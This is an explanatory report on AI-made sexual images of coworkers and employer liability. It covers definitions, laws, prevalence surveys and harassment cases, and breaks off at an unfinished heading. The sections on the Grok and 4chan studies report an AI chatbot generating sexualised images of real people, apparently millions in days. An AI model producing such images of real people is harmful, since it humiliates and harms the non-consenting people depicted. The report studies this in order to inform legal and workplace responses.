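# Synthetic sexual images of colleagues and the liability of employers

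## What counts as a synthetic intimate image

A synthetic intimate image is a sexual or nude depiction of an identifiable real person that software has made or altered. The software usually turns an ordinary photograph, such as a portrait on a company website, into a picture or video of the person naked or having sex. The person did not do what the image shows and, in this report, did not consent to it unless stated otherwise. When a colleague makes or shares such an image, the depicted worker may have a claim against that colleague and may also have one against the employer, even if no manager was involved in making it.

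Journalists mostly write "deepfake", which is a wider and vaguer term than "synthetic intimate image". In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) uses it for any image, video or audio, sexual or not, that AI has fabricated or manipulated to seem authentic. Activists reject "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent and legitimacy, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

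### The four elements

A picture counts as a synthetic intimate image when software produced its intimate content and it shows a real, identifiable person who did not consent.

Intimate content is the least settled of these. Nudity and sexual acts are at its core, but definitions differ on how much else to include. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent* that the category cover images that are sexual, nude, partially nude or of toileting, excluding what people ordinarily see on a public street. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used a much broader definition, counting sexualised depictions generally in their study of public requests to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Of the conversations they counted, 54.1% involved a change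 into a sexualised outfit and 42.2% involved a request to remove clothing or bare more of the body (one conversation could involve both). When three of the researchers independently labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate.

A sexualised but clothed picture is therefore a borderline case. A picture of a colleague's face on a body in a bikini is degrading and may well be harassment, but it is not an intimate image under a definition that depends on bare or visible body parts. A series of small edits can easily turn such a picture into an intimate image. Three quarters of the conversations in the Grok study combined two or more kinds of change, such as a new outfit, then a sheerer fabric, then a different pose, and many of these edits look harmless on their own.

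Synthetic origin distinguishes these images from authentic intimate images shared without permission. In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) treats the two as separate offences with different tests. For an authentic image of an adult, the prosecution must show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was created. For a computer-made image, it must show that the person did not consent to publication. The different test is sensible because a synthetic image can be made from a picture that was never private, such as a staff portrait. Under the test for authentic images, the maker could argue that he had exposed nothing private.

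"Depiction" also implies some realism. An obvious cartoon of a naked colleague may humiliate her and may count as harassment, but nobody would take it for a photograph. The Washington State Legislature limited its civil law on fabricated intimate images to those created or altered "in a realistic manner". The federal term "digital forgery" is stricter because it requires that a reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole, be unable to tell it from an authentic one. A clumsy composite with a visible seam at the neck could therefore be a synthetic intimate image without being a digital forgery. *S. 1837*, a bill that has passed the U.S. Senate, treats a convincing fabricated image as a digital forgery even if a label discloses that it is fake.

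A face usually identifies the person in an image, but the federal definition extends to any distinguishing characteristic, including a unique birthmark. An image of a wholly invented person does not count, and neither does one of a lookalike. If a worker finds a genuine nude photograph of a stranger who resembles a colleague and sends it round under the colleague's name, the colleague may have several complaints, but the photograph shows somebody else and no software has altered it. The answer changes if the worker uses software to generate a figure that is meant to be her. According to Bailie, an offence in New South Wales covers intimate material of a "simulated person" where the real person it is meant to represent has not consented.

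The federal definition of consent is an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, free from force, fraud or coercion. Consent applies to particular acts. A worker who poses for the staff directory has not agreed to a sexual fake, and letting a partner make one is not consent to its publication. Outsiders often cannot tell whether consent exists. Fontana and colleagues had to rely on the wording of requests, separating 57 requesters who wrote as though they were the person in the picture from 1,469 who wrote about somebody else, and they conceded that neither phrasing proves anything. An employer is better placed because it can ask the person depicted.

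Fake audio falls outside the definition because it contains no image, though it can do comparable damage at work. In Baltimore, a high school athletic director faked a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The director took a plea deal and received four months in jail, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026) recounts, and the principal settled a negligence and defamation suit against school officials. New South Wales is again an exception, because its offence covers intimate audio.

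### From several steps to one

When Reddit users began putting celebrities' faces onto nude bodies in December 2017, doing so took technical expertise and the results were uneven. The models of that time were small and trained for a narrow task. One undressing app from 2019 could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women.

The larger image models of the 2020s removed the need for skill. They have learned from vast numbers of pictures how bodies, clothes, light and skin usually look together, so they can replace one part of a photograph with something plausible. The body in the result is a guess, and the only true information about the person is what the original photograph already showed. Commercial nudification tools (apps, sites or model features that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image) let users do this by uploading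 a photograph. Ding and colleagues give a yearbook photo or a social media post as typical source material and say the process takes minutes.

For workplaces, it matters more that the tools need only one photograph than that they work quickly. Celebrities were the first targets partly because there were many pictures of them. Almost every employee now has a usable portrait online, often because the employer put it there, and colleagues can also take their own photographs. Werner, Sterba and Darcy, writing for human-resources managers, summarise a Minnesota suit against The Nature Conservancy in which five employees alleged that a superior had made explicit fakes from photographs he took of them at work and from their social media profiles. The parties settled.

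Until recently, making and publishing a synthetic intimate image were separate acts. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps in the older process: get a tool, get a picture of the target, generate the fake in private, then distribute it somewhere else. A chatbot inside a social network combines these steps. A user replies to somebody's photograph with a request, and the altered picture appears in the same public thread, as happened on a large scale with Grok from December 2025. This removes the private period in which the maker might reconsider or a coworker might report him before strangers see the image.

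### Three legal questions about one picture

A single image can raise three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes the person who made, shared or threatened to share the image. A conviction requires that both the image and the act fit the wording of a statute.

Making a synthetic intimate image may be a civil wrong, for which the depicted person can sue the maker for money or for an order to stop. A criminal statute doesn't necessarily give her that right. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly do so, according to *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an analysis from the National Association of Attorneys General. A federal right to sue over authentic images has existed since 2022, but whether it covers digital forgeries is unsettled.

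A harassment claim against an employer focuses on the worker's treatment rather than the image itself. In the United States, she must show a hostile work environment, meaning harassment because of a protected trait such as sex that is serious enough to alter her conditions of work. The image need not be nude, realistic or criminal.

An employer can be vicariously liable for a worker's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. It can also be liable for negligence if it knew or should have known of the harassment and failed to act reasonably. "The employer doesn't need to have created the deep fake", the employment lawyer Schwanda Rountree told Bloomberg Government. She would look at what the employer did once it became aware.

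### The four-stage example

A hypothetical case helps to separate the questions. A worker takes a colleague's portrait from the staff directory without her knowledge. Both are adults, and neither supervises the other.

1. At home, on his own device, he makes a realistic fake nude of her.
2. He shows it to two coworkers on his phone.
3. He posts it in a work chat.
4. He posts it publicly, where anyone can find it.

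The image is the same at every stage and meets all four elements from the start, but the stages differ in who has seen it, where copies are stored and what the employer could know. At the first stage, the employer has no ordinary way to find out about it. At the second, two employees know, but that does not yet mean the employer knows. At the third, the image is on a channel that the employer may run, and the people who see it may include a manager. Rountree lists the use of workplace equipment and a manager's involvement among the factors that courts would consider. By the fourth, strangers hold copies that the employer cannot delete.

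The stage at which a crime occurs varies by jurisdiction. In England and Wales, intentionally creating the image without consent is an offence, so the worker has committed a crime before anyone else sees it, whereas the American federal offence begins with publication through an online service. If he uses a chatbot that answers in public, the first and fourth stages happen together.

### A borderline case: Pearson v. State of Washington

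A video from the Washington State Patrol is harder to classify than a fake nude. According to a lawsuit that Trooper Collin Overend Pearson filed in Pierce County Superior Court on 19 December 2025, patrol personnel used AI that month to make a video of him and another male trooper kissing. Both men are in uniform, and a voice says, "this is SWAT training, no homo". Pearson is gay and had served for about 19 years. He alleges that numerous troopers shared the video.

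Software made the picture of two clothed men kissing, it shows an identifiable man, and nothing suggests that he agreed. Whether its content is intimate is harder to decide. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Disclosing fabricated intimate images*, the crime requires intimate body parts or sexual activity, and sexual activity includes "sexual contact" as the state's criminal code defines it. In *State v. RP* (1993), the Supreme Court of Washington found insufficient evidence of sexual contact where a junior high school student had hugged and kissed a classmate and left a mark on her neck. The majority gave almost no reasons and three justices dissented, so the decision does not set a clear rule about kissing, but it does suggest that a kiss between two clothed men falls outside the statute. The result in England would probably be similar, since the Law Commission chose images of people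 kissing as its example of pictures that are less inherently private.

Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025), in force since July 2025, creates another crime that comes closer to covering the video, because it applies to a "forged digital likeness" whether or not it is sexual. But the offender must distribute the likeness as genuine, with intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate or for another unlawful purpose. Pearson's lawyer, Mark Conrad, says the video looks real. The voiceover is evidence against its being distributed as genuine, because people who send a clip round as a joke are not obviously presenting it as a record of events. Washington has also extended its personality-rights law to AI-made likenesses, but Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) gives the effective date as 11 June 2026,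 about six months after the video.

None of this defeats the claim against the employer. Pearson alleges discrimination and retaliation under state law, invasion of privacy and a breach of his Fourth Amendment rights, and he has sued a sergeant and a trooper along with the state. The video is the last in a long list of incidents. According to KIRO 7's report on the complaint, a captain persuaded another police department to withdraw a job offer in 2023. Later that year, after Pearson overslept and missed a shift, a trooper entered his home without consent, and the patrol afterwards acknowledged that the entry was illegal. Pearson alleges that the investigation that followed effectively disclosed his sexual orientation within the agency. Given that history, a video that mocks two men for kissing is evidence of hostility because of sexual orientation, and would be even if both men were fully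 clothed.

Two supervisors elsewhere in the state have already lost their jobs over an AI video of a kiss. In 2025 a Whatcom County detective, while on duty, posted a video to his unit's group chat that showed a female detective in an open-mouth kiss with his father. My Bellingham Now's *Whatcom County Sheriff’s Lieutenant, Sergeant fired over AI sexual harassment investigation* reports that the sheriff's office dismissed a sergeant and a lieutenant who had failed to pass on her complaint, while the man who made the video kept his job. The female detective resigned and sued the county in February 2026.

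Timing weakens Pearson's case because the video and the lawsuit date from the same month, which left the patrol less than three weeks to respond to the video itself. Conrad answered for him in *An AI deepfake was final straw for a Washington State Trooper*, telling Johnson that an earlier legal claim against the state had already put it on notice to stop the mistreatment, and "instead of stopping, the conduct escalated". The patrol has declined to comment on the allegations. In 2026, Werner and colleagues listed the case as ongoing.

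## How common the images are and how often colleagues are involved

Lawsuits like Pearson's are a poor guide to how often synthetic intimate images turn up at work. A case becomes public only if the depicted person finds out, complains, gets no satisfactory answer and then sues, and even then the parties may settle before anyone establishes the facts. Researchers have instead asked people whether anyone has made a sexual fake of them, asked people whether they have made one, or counted the images on public sites. Their headline percentages range from about 1 to 34, mainly because they measured different things. None of these percentages is the share of workers whose colleagues have made such images of them.

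### What each kind of count can detect

In the four-stage example, what a researcher could detect depends on how widely the worker has shared the image. While it is only on his device, only he knows about it, and he might admit it in an anonymous survey. The colleague it depicts would honestly answer that nothing had happened to her, and she might still say so after he had shown it to two coworkers. Once he posts it in the work chat, it can lead to a complaint. Once he posts it publicly, a researcher who collects images can count it, but cannot tell from a picture of an unknown woman that the man who posted it works with her.

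Surveys of victims miss people who never learn that an image of them exists. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) suggests that women are more likely than men to be missed in this way, because some men share intimate images privately to bond with each other or to show off.

Even when victims know about the abuse, they usually don't report it to their employer. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed a representative sample of 2,127 workers about abuse through technology at work. According to Information Age's *Online workplace abuse rife but not being reported* (2026), 34% had experienced some in the previous three years, but only 15% of those had reported their most recent experience. At those rates, 340 people in a workforce of 1,000 would have experienced abuse, and about 50 would have reported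 their most recent experience. A report can also get lost inside the organisation, as in Whatcom County, where two supervisors failed to pass on the detective's complaint.

### People who say someone made an image of them

In mid-2023, Umbach and colleagues ran the largest of the victim surveys, with 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the United States, Australia and South Korea. The polling firm YouGov drew the samples to match each country's population by age, gender and region. Respondents said whether anyone had done any of five things to them without permission since they turned 18: photographed or filmed them nude, digitally altered an image of their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way, stolen an intimate image, threatened to share one, or shared one. Altered images were the least common, reported by 8.0% of respondents, while 22.6% reported at least one of the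 five.

The 8.0% is an imperfect measure of AI fakes because the question did not mention AI, so a crude cut-and-paste image from 2009 would count. A 2024 paper by Umbach and others on the same 2023 survey gave a much lower figure, with 1.2% of respondents saying that somebody had created "deepfake" nude or sexual images of them. Since both figures come from the same fieldwork, the difference cannot be growth and probably reflects the wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites 2.2% from the 2024 paper, which may also include people who had fakes of them shared or had received threats.

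A newer survey by RMIT University in Melbourne asked specifically about AI. It covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, and 7% said that since they turned 18, someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them, shared such an image, or threatened to release one. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) gives the Australian rate as 7.7%. The RMIT total is slightly below the 8.0% from 2023, even though it also counts sharing and threats. However, the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend.

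Rates this low are also sensitive to careless answers. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake or for fun, those answers would make up most of a 1.2% result. YouGov screened out bots and people who rushed through the questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### What the surveys say about colleagues

Umbach et al. asked victims who was responsible for their most significant experience. Almost half named a current or former partner, while 1.5% of female victims and 4.4% of male victims named a work colleague. That is roughly one in 300 of all women surveyed and one in 100 of all men. These are the closest figures in the survey to a workplace rate, but they cover all five kinds of abuse, most of which involve authentic images.

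Colleagues plausibly account for a larger share of the fakes than of the authentic images. Partners dominate the abuse of authentic images at least partly because they have such images or the chance to take them. A colleague usually has neither, but can get a staff portrait, which is all a nudification tool needs. The survey cannot show how much difference this makes because its question about relationships did not separate altered images from the rest.

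*Workplace technology-facilitated sexual harassment* (Flynn, Powell and Wheildon, 2024) reports an Australian survey that asked people about their own behaviour. The respondents were 3,345 adults aged 18 to 65 who had done paid or voluntary work in the previous 15 years, and 14.9% admitted to at least one form of sexual harassment at work through technology. The result became well known through the headline of a Monash University press release, *One in seven Australian adults report engaging in workplace technology-facilitated sexual harassment*. The 14.9% figure covers far more than images. The most common admissions were sending sexually suggestive comments or jokes (6.2%), making sexually explicit comments by email, text or social media (5.1%) and repeatedly asking somebody out (4.4%).

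Two items concerned intimate images. In the first, 1.9% of respondents (62 people) said they had "taken or created" an intimate image or video of somebody without consent. In the second, 1.3% (45 people) said they had shared such an image or threatened to. The rates were 3.0% and 2.0% for men and 0.8% and 0.7% for women. Adding the two items would count some people twice. Neither item separates synthetic images from real ones, so a man who secretly filmed somebody in a changing room would also answer yes to the first. The 15-year period began in July 2007, which dates the survey to about 2022, before the current image tools were widely available. The 1.9% is therefore best understood as the share of respondents who admitted making an intimate image of somebody at work without consent, by any means.

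Some of the answers also look odd. Among the 375 men who admitted to harassment of any kind through technology, 139 said they had wanted to humiliate the person, 139 to hurt the person's feelings, 143 to annoy and 143 to frighten. More than half said they had thought the person was okay with it. A quarter said their most recent target was the head of their organisation. These men may have been unusually hostile and bold, but the same pattern would also appear if some respondents just ticked each option in turn. Such answers could noticeably affect the results for a group of only 62 people.

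The survey is more useful for describing whom workplace harassers target and which channels they use. About 80% of the most recent incidents targeted a boss, manager or other coworker in the same organisation. Work email was the most common channel (31.1%), followed by a personal phone (29.1%), and 13.9% used a work account on a chat platform such as Slack or Teams. Respondents could name several channels. If images are sent through the same channels, many will pass through systems the employer runs, as in the third stage of the example, but Flynn and colleagues did not report the channels for images separately.

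In the much more recent eSafety survey, respondents mostly identified coworkers as responsible, while nearly 40% named supervisors or direct managers and just over 20% named senior managers. The regulator counted abuse as happening at work if it involved someone connected to the victim's job, even at night and on a personal device. Information Age lists examples that include creating or sharing humiliating fake photos or videos, excluding people from online meetings and monitoring them intrusively. There is no separate rate for the fakes, so the 34% is of very little use for estimating how common they are.

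### Images counted on Grok and 4chan

Counting images includes cases where the victims do not know the images exist. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies on X and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model that reads text and images together flagged 2,643 of these conversations as containing sexualised images of real people. One of the researchers checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. Excluding requests that may have come from the person depicted lowers the figure to 2.94%.

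X had already restricted Grok's image editing in January, so these rates describe the service after its first attempt to stop the abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days in the weeks before the restriction. Many of those images may show the same people.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and nine of those accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases. The researchers used an AI model to classify the people depicted, and it labelled 22.7% as private individuals, 25.1% as content creators and 23.9% as celebrities. These shares are rough because the model was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it. Most of its errors came from confusing private individuals, content creators and people in the "other" category. The researchers consider 22.7% a conservative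 estimate for private individuals.

The share of private people was much higher on 4chan, an anonymous message board where users post a photograph and ask others to turn it into pornography. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 3,661 threads from its "Adult Requests" section between 27 January and 8 March 2026. They identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos, of which 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities. Among videos alone, the share was 60.3%. They counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform as celebrities, so the people in the non-celebrity group should be fairly obscure. The AI system that sorted the pictures agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images, which is better than in the Grok study, but the exact size of the majority is still uncertain.

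Cui and colleagues describe a significant shift, because earlier studies had put non-celebrities at only 4.7% of targets. The comparison is weak because much of the earlier research examined MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed only celebrity targets. Their explanation of why researchers overlooked private targets is more convincing. Fakes of one celebrity appeared in as many as 38 threads, whereas fakes of private people rarely appeared outside the thread where someone had requested them, so the person depicted would have to come across that thread to find out.

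The authors also infer that users are targeting people within their own social circles. This is plausible, since requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by almost three to one, and a man who has a photograph of a woman who isn't famous probably got it by knowing her or following her online. But neither the 4chan nor the Grok study recorded how the requester knew the target, so a "private individual" could be a colleague, a former girlfriend, a neighbour or a stranger with an open Instagram account.

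### Sex and occupation of the people depicted

Men reported abuse at higher rates than women in two surveys. In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported abuse with AI-generated images. For altered images, Umbach and colleagues found rates of 9.4% among men and 6.6% among women. On Grok, however, 80.9% of the people depicted were feminine-presenting, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes nonconsensual intimate imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls.

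Both can be true, because a survey counts a person once however many images of her exist, and it does not count a woman who never finds out. Criminals who extort money with intimate images have increasingly targeted men, and a victim who is threatened always knows about it. Some of the male reports may also describe horseplay. One Australian man in his fifties or early sixties told Umbach and colleagues, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh." Such joking between male coworkers might help explain why male victims named a colleague about three times as often as female victims did, though a single comment is weak evidence.

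South Korea does not fit the general pattern. There, 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reported at least one of the five kinds of abuse, and women's rate exceeded men's by far more than in any other of the ten countries. The figures combine authentic and altered images, so they do not show whether Korean women are also more likely than men to be depicted in fakes.

Evidence on occupation is patchier. On Grok, about 60% of the people depicted were content creators, celebrities, adult performers or politicians. Their jobs involve being visible to the public, so a sexual fake made by a viewer or voter is connected with their work even if no colleague was involved. For those who are employees, such as a television presenter, this may be third-party harassment, which is harassment of a worker by someone who does not work for the same employer.

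Among the people in Flynn and colleagues' survey who admitted to harassment through technology, 15% worked in information, media and telecommunications, followed by 8.4% in retail and 7.4% in construction. *Workplace technology-facilitated sexual harassment*, a summary by ANROWS, which published the study, associates male-dominated workplaces with much higher rates of harassment. It bases this on the finding that 44.9% of those who admitted to harassment worked mainly with men and 16.3% mainly with women. But these are shares of perpetrators, and calculating rates would require knowing how many people work in each kind of workplace. Since three quarters of the perpetrators were men, one would expect many of them to work among men anyway.

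### Why a general rate does not give a workplace rate

To estimate reliably how often people make synthetic sexual images of colleagues, a survey would need to separate synthetic images from authentic ones, ask whether the maker was a colleague, and cover a fixed recent period. None of the four main surveys does all three.

| Survey | Separates synthetic images? | Links them to colleagues? | Period |
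|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Yes, but includes any digital alteration | Only for all five kinds of abuse together | Since age 18 |
| RMIT, in Xinhua's account | Yes | No figure given | Since age 18 |
| Flynn and colleagues | No, combines taking and creating | Yes, for people at work generally | Ever |
| eSafety, in Information Age's account | No, fakes are one example among many | Yes, for abuse generally | Last three years |

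Multiplying survey rates can fill the gap only with a rough estimate. Umbach et al. found that 6.6% of women reported an altered image and that 1.5% of female victims named a work colleague, which gives about 0.1%, or 10 women in 10,000. Replacing the 6.6% with the 3.8% from the RMIT survey lowers the estimate to about 6 in 10,000. Using the 1.2% for "deepfake" images would bring it below 2, since women reported those at a lower rate than men.

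All three calculations assume that colleagues make the same small share of fakes as they do of other abusive images. If the true share were 10%, which is a guess but not an absurd one given how little the tools require, the first calculation would give 66 women in 10,000. Including that figure, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, and the data provide no way to tell which is most accurate.

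Even if the product were correct, an employer could not use it to predict what will happen this year, because the average respondent to the 2023 survey was 46 and was asked about 28 years of adult life, probably spent in several jobs. An employer also cannot infer the number of victims from the number of makers. One person on 4chan produced 780 of the images and videos that Cui and colleagues found, and a single employee with a staff directory could likewise depict an entire department.

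Researchers could collect better evidence fairly easily by asking workers whether, in the past year, they had seen or heard of an AI-made sexual image of a coworker. This would pick up cases at the second stage of the example, in which two coworkers have seen the picture but the woman in it doesn't know about it. Such cases may not be counted at present, although this method would count some images several times.

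### Effects on working life

Almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported an effect on at least one area of their lives, such as health, relationships, work or finances. Because the figure combines all of these, it does not show how many people left a job or cut back on work. Women reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health.

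For image-based abuse in general, Umbach and colleagues found that 61.4% of victims reported some harm, most often to their mental health (33.4%). The questionnaire had no option for "no impact", but 74% of the 274 written answers under "other" that the researchers coded described no effect. Several of these respondents said they were unconcerned because nobody else had seen the image. This is some evidence that much of the harm comes from other people seeing the image, and in a workplace those are people the victim has to keep dealing with.

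Victims' reluctance to complain also limits what an employer can do. In the 2023 survey, 30.9% of victims had told nobody. Workers in the eSafety survey who had stayed silent mostly wanted to distance themselves from the experience or avoid attention, feared repercussions, or believed that nothing would happen. One worker in six was not confident that their workplace would actively deal with a report.

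Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said that abuse through technology at work can deter people from pursuing leadership positions and, in some cases, limit their ability to stay in the workforce. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 20 employers' representatives, regulators, technology providers and safety experts, many of whom described a "chilling effect" that drives women in particular out of social and news media. These informed judgements concern online abuse as a whole and do not measure how many workers withdrew because of a synthetic image. A survey of current workers would undercount them because it would exclude anyone who had left the workforce.

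Most of the people responsible seem to have kept their jobs. Of the 498 people in the Australian survey who admitted to harassment through technology, 38.6% said someone had made a formal complaint about them. Eighty-eight said their employer had disciplined them, 29 said they had resigned, and five said the person they harassed had received compensation.

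## When an image makes a workplace hostile

A worker who learns that colleagues are sharing a fake nude of her does not automatically have a harassment claim. American courts have no special test for AI-made images, and Bloomberg Government reports that they would apply their existing harassment test. The two appeals most useful for judging claims about such images concerned a photograph of a lookalike and a real video.

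### The American and British tests

The main American statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination at work. A worker who alleges a hostile work environment under Title VII must show that the conduct was unwelcome, that it happened because of a protected trait such as sex, and that it was severe or pervasive enough to alter her conditions of work and create an abusive environment. Courts judge hostility from both her point of view and that of a reasonable person in her position. She must also show a basis for holding her employer liable for the conduct.

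In Great Britain, section 26 of the Equality Act 2010 defines harassment as unwanted conduct that is of a sexual nature or relates to a protected characteristic such as sex. The conduct must have the purpose or effect of violating the worker's dignity or creating an "intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or ..." for her. When a worker relies on effect, the employment tribunal must consider her perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have had that effect.

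The British test is easier to meet in two respects. Sexual conduct counts without proof that the worker's sex was the reason for it, and section 26 does not require the conduct to be severe or pervasive. A single fake nude could therefore be enough, although a tribunal can still reject the claim if it finds the worker's reaction unreasonable.

### Unwelcome, and because of sex

A worker seldom has difficulty showing that a synthetic intimate image was unwelcome. If the picture is authentic, an employer may argue that she shared it herself and didn't mind who saw it, but she had no part in making a fake. A dispute is more likely if she had previously joined in sexual banter. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, addressed this situation in its *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace* (2024), which it has since rescinded.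 The guidance said that employees sometimes go along with conduct because they see no other choice, and that accepting one kind of sexual joking does not mean accepting something more severe. For example, a woman who laughed when a colleague put her face on a film poster did not, by laughing, agree to a fake nude.

The second element, that the conduct happened because of sex, is usually easy to prove when men share a sexual image of a female colleague. Courts readily infer that they shared it because she is a woman. The harasser need not desire her, so it is no defence that he only meant to embarrass her.

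Male victims have a harder argument to make, but it can help that the image is fake. In *Gallagher v. AEG Management Brooklyn*, a federal judge in New York allowed a man's claim to proceed over pictures that included one altered to show him with bare breasts. Pospis Law's *Male Plaintiff Sufficiently Alleges Gender Discrimination Under the NYC Human Rights Law* (2017) quotes the judge's reasoning that breasts are a female body part, so the picture undermined the plaintiff's identity as a man. Whoever altered the picture chose what to mock, and that choice was evidence of the motive. But the judge was applying New York City's human rights law, which sets what he called a "low bar", and the same picture might not be enough under Title VII.

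### Severe or pervasive

The more serious the conduct is, the less often it has to happen to make a workplace hostile. Courts consider its frequency and seriousness, whether it was physically threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with the victim's work. In its guidance, the EEOC listed acts that courts had found severe enough on a single occasion, including sexual assault, the display of a noose and a threat to deny job benefits to someone who rejects sexual advances. The list did not include intimate images, though the EEOC said it was not exhaustive.

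A fake image can humiliate a worker even though it reveals nothing about her body. An employer might argue that this makes it less serious than an authentic image, which is a fair point about privacy but not about humiliation. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that a sexually explicit drawing of a woman's body, posted in a men's facility at the hospital where she worked, supported her claim. *Carranza v. City of Los Angeles*, a 2025 opinion published by FindLaw, includes the drawing among several older examples. The EEOC gives the example of two workers who posted photographs of a Black colleague beside a character from *Planet of the Apes*. Nobody would have taken the comparison as fact, but the EEOC concluded that the post, together with the workers' other conduct, created a hostile work environment.

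Realism can still make the harm worse. If colleagues think a fake is real, the worker also has to cope with their belief that she posed for it, and she can correct them only by drawing attention to the picture.

The worker's own statement that she found the conduct hostile generally satisfies the subjective half of the test. She does not have to show that her performance fell or that she suffered psychological injury. However, some victims in the 2023 survey of ten countries said they were unconcerned because nobody else had seen the image. A worker who felt that way would not have a claim under Title VII, even if most people in her position would have been horrified.

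A worker can cite a fake nude of somebody else as part of a hostile environment, but it is weaker evidence than a fake nude of herself. Pospis Law's *Sex-Based Hostile Work Environment Claim Dismissed on Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes *Isasi v. Department of Education of the City of New York*, which a federal judge decided in July 2026. Members of a group chat had shared memes about politicians, including a cartoon of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez taking off the last of her clothes. The judge dismissed the sex-based claim without a trial, partly because none of the images showed or purported to show the plaintiff. She contrasted them with images in two earlier cases, including *Gallagher*, that put the plaintiff's face on a nude body.

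### Carranza v. City of Los Angeles

Captain Lillian Carranza led the Commercial Crimes Division of the Los Angeles Police Department, where she supervised about 100 employees. In mid-November 2018, while she was on holiday in Hawaii, her lawyer called to tell her that a nude photograph of a woman who resembled her was circulating in the department. It was a close-up of the woman, topless and pursing her lips. Carranza reported it to the city agency that handles such complaints and flew home early.

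In mid-December Carranza asked the department's investigator for a notice from the police chief saying that sharing the photograph was inappropriate. On 22 December a detective in her division, Armando Munoz, told her he had passed three uniformed officers, including a supervisor, looking at it in a station hallway and commenting on her breasts. He said he heard people talking about it everywhere he went. Carranza emailed a deputy chief, who asked her to identify the officers. She replied that an investigation alone would not stop hundreds or thousands of employees, and asked the department to tell its staff immediately that the woman was not her and that distributing the photograph was misconduct. On Christmas Eve she went to an emergency room with high blood pressure, palpitations and shortness of breath, and stayed in hospital overnight.

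The chief, Moore, testified that he believed the photograph was meant to harass and embarrass Carranza and that sharing it was misconduct, but he decided against a notice. He thought a notice would "appease" her, but feared it would embarrass her further by leading some 13,000 people to ask what the photograph was and how to find it. He also worried about disrupting the investigation. Nobody told Carranza what he had decided or why.

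Moore's first worry was reasonable in principle, because a notice about a photograph also draws attention to it, but many officers apparently knew about this one already. When a watch commander asked a group of about 30 officers and two or three sergeants whether they had seen "compromising" photographs of women in the department, more than half raised their hands. She told Moore's closest aide what she had seen and urged that the chief address the photograph in a roll-call video, but she never heard of any follow-up.

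Carranza sued the city in January 2019 under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. By August the department had finished its investigation, identifying four separate incidents and 10 to 13 people who had seen the photograph. It concluded that an unknown employee had circulated the photograph throughout the department as a picture of Carranza. The department called this serious misconduct but disciplined nobody, saying it could not identify who was responsible.

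The seven-day trial took place in September 2022. Carranza described male officers grinning at her in lifts and colleagues falling silent and looking at their phones as she approached. She could no longer comfortably speak to the press and the public, which was part of her job. The jury found that colleagues had harassed her because she was a woman, that the harassment was severe or pervasive, and that the city knew or should have known about it and failed to take immediate corrective action. It awarded her $4 million for non-economic harm, including $2.5 million for future harm.

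On appeal, the city did not dispute that the conduct was unwelcome, that it was because of sex, or that the department had failed to correct it. The city argued that the harassment was not severe or pervasive because Carranza had proved only one incident, at one station, and had learned of it by phone. Nobody had joked to her about the photograph or insulted her directly. The trial judge had kept her from telling the jury how she learned of other viewings, so the only evidence of what she knew about specific incidents was her lawyer's call and her conversation with Munoz.

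The California Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in May 2025. It held that these two conversations gave her good reason to believe that "dozens if not hundreds" of officers were sharing the photograph, and that a worker can experience harassment by knowing about it as well as by witnessing it. The court wrote that the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act "does not reward discretion in harassing behaviors". It also counted the department's inaction as evidence of how severe the harassment was, since unpunished misconduct can do more harm. An employer that ignores a complaint may therefore both strengthen the underlying claim and make itself easier to hold liable.

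The judgment has limits as a precedent. An appeal court reviewing a jury's verdict considers only whether substantial evidence supports it, so the judges did not decide that every jury would have to find such facts severe or pervasive. They also did not rule on whether Moore should have issued the notice, because the city had not appealed against the finding that it failed to act.

### The photograph was not shown to be AI-made

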